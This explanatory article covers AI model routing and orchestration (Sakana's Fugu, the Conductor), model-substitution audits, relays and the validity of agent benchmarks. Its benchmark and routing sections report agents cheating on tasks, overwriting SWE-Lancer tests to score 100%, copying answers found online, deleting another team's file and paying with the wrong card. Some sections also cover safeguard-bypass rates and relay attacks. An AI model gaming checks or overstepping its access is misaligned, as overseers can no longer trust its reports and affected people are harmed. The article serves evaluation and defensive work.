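Fugu chooses a model again at every turn, so it can switch models in the middle of a task. In one programming task, GPT-5.5 set up the files and tried to merge two versions of a program. When the merge failed, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved the conflict. A router that chose only once would have had to predict the failed merge. On Terminal Bench, the benchmark this task comes from, Fugu scored 80.2, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 78.2 and Opus at 74.6. But Fugu, too, can do worse than the best single model in its pool. On SWE-Bench Pro it scored 59.0, and always choosing Opus would have given 69.2.

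### Writing the workflow: the Conductor and Fugu-Ultra

Fugu-Ultra is based on the Conductor, a language model with 7 billion parameters that writes its plan in words. As described in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025), it produces three lists of equal length: the subtasks, the worker for each subtask, and the earlier answers that each worker may see. Given a programming problem, for example, it asked one model to devise an efficient algorithm and a second to write the code with access to the first model's answer. A workflow can have up to five steps, and the last step's output is the answer.

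The Conductor learned by reinforcement learning on only 960 problems. For each problem it wrote a group of different workflows, and software ran them all. A workflow got a reward of 0 if the software could not read its lists, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. The training method, GRPO, then compares each reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

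If four workflows receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, their values of *A* are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes workflows like the first more likely and workflows like the last less likely. If all four receive the same reward, the Conductor learns nothing from that problem.

The Conductor learned to plan and to check its work during training, although no rule required it to do either. It also learned to use more steps for harder problems. General-knowledge questions usually got one or two steps, and programming problems often got three or four. The Conductor averaged about three steps out of a possible five, even though the reward has no term for cost and so gave it no direct incentive to make fewer calls.

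Fugu-Ultra applies this design to tasks in which the workers use tools, for example to run programs or edit files. This caused a problem that Sakana AI calls "orchestration collapse", in which workers that can see everything that happened before follow the approach of the first one to act and add little. Fugu-Ultra therefore hides each worker's tool calls from the others in the same workflow, except for results shared under its plan. Workers can see tool calls from earlier workflows in the conversation, so they do not have to search for the same files again.

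### Changing the pool

Sakana AI has since updated Fugu several times. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points at the same price after the company added newer workers. Fugu-Ultra is now at version 2.0, which has training data up to 28 August 2026 and a pool that contains neither Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 nor OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*. The page describes the pool's models as open and specialised, whereas the first version relied on leading closed models. The family now also includes Fugu Max, which has the largest pool and is designed for low cost, and Fugu Cyber, which is for security work.

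Removing a worker from the pool is much easier than adding one because Sakana AI does not have to retrain Fugu. The Conductor research suggests how an orchestrator can cope with a smaller pool. Nielsen and colleagues further trained their model with a random subset of workers for each question, and it then worked well with only the open models or only the closed ones. Adding a model is harder because the orchestrator has not been trained to use its strengths. Adding a top model takes about two weeks of training and evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Sakana claims its AI model router Fugu Ultra v1.1 now beats Fable*. What the orchestrator has learned about a model can also go out of date when the supplier updates it.

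A clustering router such as Avengers is easier to update than a trained orchestrator. To add a model, an engineer runs it on the training questions and records its score in each of the router's 64 clusters. A trained orchestrator has learned the strengths of a particular pool of models, so the orchestrator and the pool are not fully separate modules.

Prices affect routing too. Until 5 January 2027, a customer of the standard Fugu pays the rate of the worker that Fugu picks, or of the most expensive one if several are active. After that, Sakana AI will charge a fixed $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for requests of ordinary length, whichever workers Fugu uses. This will make the customer's bill easier to predict. But when Fugu picks a cheaper worker, Sakana AI will keep the saving and the customer will bear any loss of quality, so the company and the customer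 may want different values of λ.

### Why an orchestrator might succeed where routers fail

A router that picks one model per question can never do better than the Oracle, because it can only return an answer that one of the models gives. An orchestrator can exceed this limit by combining the work of several models. In one of Sakana AI's examples, Fugu-Ultra had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separately answer a question about the video game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*. GPT misapplied a rule and Gemini got a number wrong, so the Oracle would have scored zero choosing between their answers. A second instance of Gemini then compared the two attempts and combined their correct parts into a right answer.

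An orchestrator can also assign one model to check another. When a task required a server for software packages, GPT-5.5 built one and concluded from a test that it was reachable. Claude Opus 4.8 then found that the test had reached a leftover process instead. A second copy of GPT-5.5 might have missed the same error. Sakana AI selected both examples, so they show that such corrections happen, but not how often.

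How well a system instructs its models may matter as much as which models it chooses. Nielsen and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Conductor in the same way as the larger one. By the end of training, the two used the same workers in the same proportions, yet the larger one scored higher on LiveCodeBench. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better-written subtasks. A conventional router could not have made this gain, because it forwards the user's request unchanged.

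Extra computation may also explain the gains. An orchestrator that calls several models uses more computation than a single model answering once, and a single model would also improve if it could reason for longer. Xu and colleagues tested for this by giving individual models five times the usual output limit, and Trinity still outperformed them. The Conductor's results are less clear. With tight limits on the workers, it scored 66.7 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the best worker scored 46.7. When all models could reason at full length, the scores were 93.3 and 90.8. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the lead shrank from six problems to less than one. Part of the original gain may have come from getting around the limits.

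Sakana AI and its collaborators produced all of these comparisons and ran the rival routers themselves. LLMRouterBench did not test Trinity, the Conductor or Fugu. A fair test would give every method the same pool of models and the same budget, and would include Best Single, the baseline that many earlier routers failed to beat. It would also have to run the workflows from scratch, because LLMRouterBench's stored answers do not include how a model would respond to a different instruction or another model's draft.

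For the expense assistant, a full workflow would be excessive for most requests. Sakana AI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Fugu-Ultra, so a request with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 16 cents, about 50 times as much as on GPT-6 Luna. The company could save Fugu-Ultra for disputed charges and other hard cases, but it would then need a router that can recognise them.

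## Risks of routing: which model answered, and under which safeguards

The routing formula weighs the expected quality of an answer against its price. It has no term for other behavior, such as cheating on a task or helping with a dangerous request. Models differ widely in how often they do such things, so the router's choice of model also affects the level of risk.

### How much models differ

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures *reward hacking*, or how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. That test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100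 MB file that another team was still using.

The table gives three of the measurements for recent models. The last two columns show how often a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards succeeds.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical weapons: safeguards fail | Biological weapons: safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
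| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Other models cheat far more often. Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Imagine a router that sends 70% of a company's work to Gemini 3.8 Flash and the rest to Gemini 4 Neon. The average rate of cheating would be

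0.7 × 62.8% + 0.3 × 8.0% ≈ 46%.

A company that had tested only Neon would expect 8%. Sending as little as 4% of the work to Flash would push the average above 10%.

These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the company's tasks offer as many chances to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios, that the router spreads those chances evenly between the two models, and that the company's own scaffold doesn't affect how often the models cheat. The last assumption is the weakest. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, although four models cheated more when told not to.

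A router can also learn to prefer models that cheat. Kouremetis found that models given the ordinary instructions passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. A router trained on pass rates will favour a model that passes 50% of its tasks, but only 25% without cheating, over one that passes 40% honestly. Sakana AI trained Fugu partly on whether whole tasks succeeded, and this method has the same weakness wherever an agent can fool the check for success.

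The same arithmetic can work in the company's favour. If the router sent 70% of the work to GPT-6.2 Sol instead of Flash, the average would be about 3%, less than half of Neon's own rate. The company could build this into the routing formula by choosing the model with the highest value of

*q*ⱼ(*x*) − λ*c*ⱼ − μ*h*ⱼ(*x*),

where *h*ⱼ(*x*) is the probability that model *j* cheats on request *x* and μ is the amount of quality the company would give up to avoid one certain case of cheating. With μ at 0.2, Flash would start 11 percentage points behind Neon. But somebody has to measure *h* for every model, and again after every update, and the measurement is useful only if the model that the router picks is the one that answers.

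### How to check which model answered

A customer who calls a model over the internet sees only the returned text and a model name supplied by the seller. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains why a seller might quietly use a different model. Smaller models cost less to run, as do *quantised* models, which store their numbers less precisely. A seller with overloaded machines may also divert requests to another version without meaning to deceive anyone.

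An auditor collects answers and tests whether two probability distributions are equal. *P*_spec(*y*|*x*) is the chance that the advertised model answers prompt *x* with text *y*, and *P*_actual(*y*|*x*) is the chance that the service does.

The simplest test is to ask the model its name, but a seller can defeat this with a hidden instruction to give a different name. Another test is to train a classifier on the models' styles. In earlier work, such classifiers distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues tried them on original and quantised versions of the same model, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

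A statistical test that compares samples of answers could detect quantisation in some larger models. But when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, the test flagged the seller about as often as it would flag an honest one. A seller can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Newer methods extract more information from text alone. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present an audit called IRIS, which asks a service for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has biases of its own that a classifier can learn. If a seller replaces a fraction ε of the answers, the customer receives a mixture

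*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*,

where *P* is the distribution of answers from the advertised model and *R* that of the substitute. IRIS counts answers that look untypical of the advertised model. Let α be their share when the genuine model answers, *q* their share when the substitute answers, and *f* their share from the service under audit. Then

ε ≈ (*f* − α)/(*q* − α).

If α is 2%, *q* is 42% and *f* is 14%, the seller is replacing about 30% of the answers (ε). At that rate, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average in tests with commercial models, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These results cover only pairs of models that IRIS can tell apart reasonably well. If the auditor has no samples from the substitute, *q* is unknown and the method gives only a lower limit for ε.

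Honest services also differ in how they run the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists choices that sellers make, usually without documenting them, including how much randomness to allow, which default instructions to add and which software runs the model. In a live audit, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of services that offered the same model, because they differed in quantisation and low-level software. A flag therefore shows that two services differ, but not that either is dishonest.

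Outside auditors may have even less information. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes auditors as usually unable to control the prompts or see the seller's logs, and proposes using summaries of a model's reasoning as evidence.

Cai and colleagues consider the most robust remedy to be a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a chip that can prove cryptographically which software and model it is running. When they ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%. With this hardware, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller, and the seller has to agree to offer the service. For its expense assistant, the company would need that agreement from all three model suppliers. To know which model decides on refunds, it would also need the hotel chain's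 agreement.

### Relays between the customer and the model

Some customers buy access to models through a *relay*, a service that forwards their requests to model suppliers. Relays often charge less than the suppliers or accept customers from countries that the suppliers don't serve. Encryption protects the connections on either side of the relay, but not the text inside it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a relay holds every prompt and reply in readable form, including everything that passes between an agent and its tools.

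Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial relays that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested three of the relays on eight models each. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with known "fingerprints". In trials where the true model was known, the test wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce less than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the 11 failures.

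On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through the relays. Under one type of attack, answers sold as Gemini's were less harmful than the real Gemini's, while under another, answers sold as GPT-5 Mini's were more harmful than the real ones. A safety researcher using such a relay could miss a danger in the named model or report one that it doesn't have.

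In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They used questions that the genuine models usually get right and cheaper models often get wrong. Seven of the ten low-priced relays differed from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This is weak evidence that price predicts reliability, because the sample was not random and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). When they retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for seven, in some cases perhaps by chance.

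They also simulated substitution to measure how often their test would miss it. When GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra's, the test detected the substitution in only 4% of simulations. Because Luna is so much cheaper, a relay could cut its costs by nearly a quarter this way and would probably pass the test.

Some problems are easier to find. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. For one identical question, OpenAI's service counted 36 input tokens and three relays counted about 4,400. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the extra tokens were hidden instructions or false accounting, but account balances showed that at least one relay charged for its extra tokens. The researchers advise customers to enforce tool permissions in their own software, which in the expense assistant means the scaffold.

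A relay can also attack its users, which is worse than selling them the wrong model. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) examined 428 relays, 400 of them free. Nine inserted malicious code into replies, and 17 touched login credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers, but the two results are compatible because the studies tested different relays in different ways. Wu and colleagues sent harmless, self-contained requests to 20 commercial services, whereas most of the relays that Liu and colleagues examined were free, and two of those they caught used triggers to avoid detection.

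If the expense assistant used a dishonest relay, the relay could change an amount or account number in a reply while keeping the format correct. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that model suppliers sign their replies cryptographically, so that customers can detect any change. This suits a relay, which should pass text on untouched, better than an orchestrator, which combines and rewrites what the models return. The company could check the signature on each model's contribution, but no model supplier could sign the combined answer.

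### ChatGPT's automatic router

Routing reached a mass audience on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A router sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. It replaced a menu that had let paying users choose between models such as GPT-4o and o3.

The router broke on the first day and did not work for hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Because both models were called GPT-5, users had no easy way to tell a weak model from a faulty router.

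Many users also objected to losing GPT-4o, whose conversational style they preferred. Within days OpenAI gave it back to paying users and added a choice between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", so people could overrule the router. In December 2025 it stopped automatic switching for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan, who then got the fast model unless they asked for more reasoning. Altman had earlier reported that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7% after the router's launch. Reasoning takes longer and costs OpenAI more, so ending automatic switching saved time and money, but it also left the choice to users who had rarely chosen reasoning before the router.

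OpenAI has since made the models less visible. In June 2026 it replaced the model names in ChatGPT's menu with levels of "Intelligence", as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *ChatGPT突然改版！奥特曼：IPO不着急* (2026). In August, free and Go users got a new default model and a "Think" button for deeper answers, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Is Removing ChatGPT's Text Limits Next Week* (2026). These users can now control how much effort goes into an answer, which is probably what most of them care about. But a level or a button can keep its name when OpenAI changes the model behind it, so it doesn't reliably identify which model answered.

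### Routing requests to a safer model

Companies also use routing to reduce harm. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen, because, it argued, reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, users of GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users therefore had to suspect a switch to find out about it.

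Other systems move risky requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with many of the queries that Fable 5.2's safeguards flag. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, using the older GPT-5.2 to answer requests that appeared to pose a cybersecurity risk. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the checks could flag legitimate work, and it asked users to report mistakes. It also said that request logs would show which model had responded and that its command-line program would display a notice.

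Neither of OpenAI's announcements included an error rate, which matters a lot when risky requests are rare. If 100 of 100,000 messages were risky, a check that caught 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would switch 90 risky messages and 999 harmless ones, so about 92% of the switches would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but a similar imbalance arises whenever a fairly accurate check looks for something uncommon.

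The harm from a routing mistake depends on which model receives the message. Someone whose harmless question goes to a more careful model loses a few seconds. A security engineer whose request goes to a weaker model may get worse code and, if not told about the switch, blame the model they thought they were using.

In a composed system, the notice also has to reach the software. Suppose the expense assistant processes an invoice for a penetration test, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. If Supplier C's safeguards flag the text and a weaker model answers, a router that doesn't receive the notice will record the result as the large model's work. Its estimates of quality and risk will be wrong for both models. A field in the reply naming the model that answered would prevent this, provided the supplier fills it in truthfully.

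Attackers can also manipulate routers through the text they send. For example, *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can direct requests to expensive models.

These risks don't make routing worse than relying on one model. A router can reserve each model for the work it does safely, while a company with a single model has to accept that model's weaknesses on every request. Sakana AI points out that customers can also apply privacy and compliance rules to a pool of models without retraining the orchestrator. For example, the expense assistant could send medical receipts only to a model that runs on the company's own machines. But this rule protects employees only if the router recognises a medical receipt before it sends the image elsewhere.

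### Fugu-Cyber and limits on access to one model

Suppliers and governments sometimes restrict a model because of what it can do. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the US government's order of June 2026 covered its successor, Mythos 5. These restrictions achieve less if a system built from other models can do the same work.

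In July 2026, Sakana AI introduced Fugu-Cyber, a version of Fugu for security work. *Introducing Fugu-Cyber* reports a success rate of 86.9% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can analyse large programs and verify real vulnerabilities in them, and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, which tests whether it can turn threat reports into working detection rules. The company calls these results comparable to those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model.

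The first Fugu worked without Mythos Preview or Fable 5, but the announcement of Fugu-Cyber doesn't name the models in its pool. If the pool includes restricted security models, Fugu-Cyber still depends on access to them. If it contains only ordinary public models, the case against limiting such access is much stronger.

Equal scores on two benchmarks also don't establish equal ability to cause harm. CTI-REALM measures defensive work, and verifying a vulnerability is only one step in an attack. Sakana AI argues, as a caution to defenders, that access to a frontier model achieves little in large organisations without security experts and well-designed software around it. Inexperienced attackers would face some of the same obstacles.

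A limit on one model therefore reduces what people can do by roughly the difference between that model and the best system they can build without it. By Sakana AI's figures, that difference is small on the two tasks it measured. The limit can still delay people, because somebody has to build and train the alternative. It also keeps the strongest model out of other people's combined systems, which it might have made even stronger.

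To get access to Fugu-Cyber, customers must describe their intended use and provide verified contact details. Sakana AI's staff review every application by hand, and the terms of use forbid offensive misuse. A company that combines other models therefore now decides, at least in part, who may have this level of ability, a decision previously made by the developers of the restricted models. A group that trained its own orchestrator on publicly available models would face no such review of the whole system. Each supplier's safeguards would still apply, but only to the requests it received.

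## Shared benchmarks: what a score says about a composed system

To compare systems like these, people usually start with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a scaffold. The benchmark gives each run a score between 0 and 1. The same model in a different scaffold is therefore a different agent and may get a different score.

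For a composed system, the pair becomes a longer list: every model in the pool, the scaffold, the tools, the router, the budget of time and tokens, and the grader that decides what counts as success. The list also needs a date, because some suppliers replace the model behind the same address without notice, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), people use the same score to compare models, track progress in the field and decide which agent to deploy. The paper argues that only the last use is well defined, because the score describes the whole agent.

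### What different tests can certify

| Test | Example for the expense assistant | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test | Does the ledger server list its tools in the required form? | The software follows the protocol rules that the test covers |
| Component benchmark | Does the document model read 1,000 sample receipts correctly? | That model, with that prompt, reads similar receipts at about the measured rate |
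| Whole-system benchmark | Does the assistant settle 300 sample claims? | That configuration completes similar tasks at about the measured rate |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a public suite of conformance tests for its official software kits. MCP's *SDK Tiers* requires a 100% pass rate for the top tier and 80% for the second. The rate excludes pending, skipped and disputed tests, as well as tests of experimental features. On 27 July 2026, MCP's *The Official Ruby SDK for MCP Reaches 1.0* (2026) announced a 100% pass rate for the Ruby kit, which implemented two 2025 versions of the protocol. The score was accurate, but it did not cover the new version that the project published the next day and that developers were about to adopt.

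A developer could also use a fully conforming kit to connect the expense assistant to a tool that copies every receipt to a stranger's server. Every message would still follow the rules if the tool described its inputs properly and returned well-formed results.

Component benchmarks measure the behaviour of one part at a time. The document model might read 99% of receipts correctly while the router sends the creased ones to the small model. A whole-system benchmark would catch the resulting wrong claims, though it might not reveal which part caused them. A company needs both kinds of benchmark if it wants to repair its system as well as grade it.

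### When a pass does not mean success

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for agent benchmarks and applies it to ten popular ones. The checklist is based on two conditions, *task validity* and *outcome validity*. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark claims to measure. It has outcome validity if the grader reports success exactly when the agent has completed the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

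Their best-known example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In 38% of the tasks in its airline section, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts these tasks as successes if the booking records stay the same. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by a GPT-4o agent. A benchmark for the expense assistant would have the same fault if it included improper claims and checked only that the ledger had not changed.

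SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the files and overwrite them without the password. By replacing each test with a statement that is always true, the agent could score 100% without solving any task.

Errors in a benchmark can also lower a score. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some of them on live websites. Changes to those sites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 problems in the section on the Chrome browser, which made one leading agent's score in that section 28 points too low.

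*Automating ML for Science* (2026) has since used the checklist to describe a test of agents that try to improve published machine-learning results. A separate agent computes the scores on data that the tested agent cannot access, and another inspects every run for attempts to game the evaluation. The paper reports that the main gap is the lack of a human researcher's result for comparison.

### Varying the model, the scaffold and the benchmark

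Even with a sound grader, it is still unclear which part of the system produced the score. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), Kapoor and colleagues varied the parts to try to separate their effects. They ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. The tasks covered programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

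On the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 cost $171 to run in the SeeAct scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in the Browser-Use scaffold. Their scores differed by only two percentage points. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so a comparison using only one scaffold would have favoured one supplier.

HAL also compared scaffolds written for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a set of programming tasks. A company whose scaffold has to handle every kind of request can therefore expect a lower score than the one published for a specialised scaffold.

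Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the records of the runs. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents took actions that would do serious damage outside a test, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Web benchmarks typically give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details, even though the leak is much more serious.

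The records also revealed a fault in the testing. One of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench included examples taken from the benchmark's own tasks. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded those results.

### When only the scaffold changes

Several studies from 2026 report large differences between scaffolds running the same model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* cites scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for the same model in two scaffolds on another benchmark. The lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens.

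Some of these differences could be chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed a single scaffold setting in τ-bench, and GPT-4o's score moved by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. The noise in a single run was 0.133, or two tasks, so the study presents its result as an estimate, not a hypothesis test.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this noise by running seven models in three widely used scaffolds on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then repeating many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best.

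With particular models, though, the scaffolds' scores did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on a larger set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above one of them on the hard set. The first result is probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the length limit, and OpenCode did not. On the larger set, 34 of Qwen's runs in OpenCode ended with a response cut off at the limit, and 33 of those runs failed. Depending on the pairing, the most expensive scaffold cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to about four times as much.

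Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far such results support a ranking. They analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, including HAL's nine. Suppose that an evaluation uses *n*ᵢ tasks and *n*ₐ scaffolds. The reliability of its ranking of models is

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/*n*ᵢ + σ²_MA/*n*ₐ + σ²_e/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ)).

Here σ²_M is the variance due to lasting differences between the models. σ²_IM measures how much a model's advantage depends on the task, and σ²_MA measures how much it depends on the scaffold. σ²_e is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 would mean the ranking stays the same with new tasks and new scaffolds.

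To take invented values, if the first three variances are each 1 and σ²_e is 3.3, the reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds is about 0.64. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because adding tasks doesn't reduce σ²_MA/*n*ₐ. Using six scaffolds with the original 50 tasks would raise it to about 0.83.

The real data show the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097. Across benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Rankings of complete systems, with each model fixed in its scaffold, were more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994.

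These findings are compatible with Liu and Han's. HAL's scaffolds include specialised research programs and a general-purpose one, whereas Liu and Han compared three finished products, mostly on one kind of work. Scaffolds that are all competent probably differ less on average. Both studies still find that a model's result can depend on the scaffold it runs in.

A composed system often puts several models behind one scaffold, which may work well with some of them and badly with others. If the expense assistant's scaffold cut off long answers from one of its models, only the requests routed to that model would be affected, and the average score might barely change. A whole-system benchmark is therefore good evidence about which of two complete systems did better on its tasks, but much weaker evidence that a particular model or router caused the difference.

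### Benchmarks that use MCP and A2A

Testing a system on a benchmark requires connecting the two, and the quality of that connection affects the score. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A shared interface such as MCP can reduce this problem.

MCPMark, a 2025 benchmark, gives agents 127 tasks on services such as GitHub and Notion through MCP servers. In its original results, GPT-5 succeeded in 52.6% of single runs but completed only 33.9% of the tasks in all four runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have completed less than 8% of the tasks in all four. GPT-5 therefore did some tasks reliably and others only occasionally. The scores are old, but the gap between them is still instructive because a company that handles thousands of claims needs reliability.

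AgentBeats, a platform from the University of California, Berkeley, uses an agent as the evaluator, called the "green agent", to test another agent, called the "purple agent". The green agent sends the task over A2A, the purple agent can use tools through MCP, and the green agent then marks the result. Most benchmarks are programs that call an agent in their own way, so each needs a custom connection. With AgentBeats, any agent that supports A2A and MCP can in principle take any test without one.

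Shared benchmarks suit composed systems well, because the evaluator doesn't need to know how many models are inside. A company could submit the whole expense assistant, including the router, in nearly the form its employees use. An outsider could test the hotel chain's agent without seeing its refund rules, if the chain agreed.

The same opacity limits what the score means, because an Agent Card doesn't name the model and the operator could enter the test with one model and serve customers with another. A green agent that uses a language model to judge answers also needs checking. Zhu and colleagues recommend evidence of a judge's accuracy, consistency and agreement with people. They found that the language model judging answers for WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, accepted empty replies as correct on some tasks. A2A would not prevent such an error, because it delivers empty replies like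 any others.

### Reading Fugu's published scores

Sakana AI's Fugu is a useful case for studying how to read benchmark scores because it is a composed system and its technical report describes the set-up. A caption in the report attributes every score except Fugu's own to the models' makers. But according to the appendix, the makers supplied all the rivals' scores on only three of the eleven benchmarks in the main comparison. The rivals' scores came from independent leaderboards on four others and from more than one source on three. On the remaining one, Sakana AI ran the rival models itself.

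| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Best single model | Source of rivals' scores | How Sakana AI tested Fugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | Their makers | mini-SWE-agent, up to 1,000 turns |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | Makers or the public leaderboard | Terminus 2, up to 500 turns |
| LiveCodeBench | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Vals AI | EvalScope, with a correction to how programs read input |
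| LiveCodeBench Pro | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | Sakana AI | Text only, no tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | Makers or Artificial Analysis | No tools |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Artificial Analysis | Updated versions of three software packages |

Fugu's lead on SWE-Bench Pro is 4.5 points, while changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on that benchmark by 9.5 points. The lead could still be real. Sakana AI used a minimal scaffold for Fugu, so the comparison may understate Fugu's advantage if the other models' makers used richer ones. Sakana AI also reports consistent results for Fugu in a second scaffold.

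Sakana AI corrected its testing software for LiveCodeBench, which was rejecting some valid programs. The correction was reasonable, but the rivals' scores came from another organisation's tests. If those tests had the same fault, the rivals lost points for correct answers.

LiveCodeBench Pro is the fairest comparison because one company ran all the systems. Fugu-Ultra led by 2.4 points on that benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, it led by 0.2 points, or five of the 2,500 questions.

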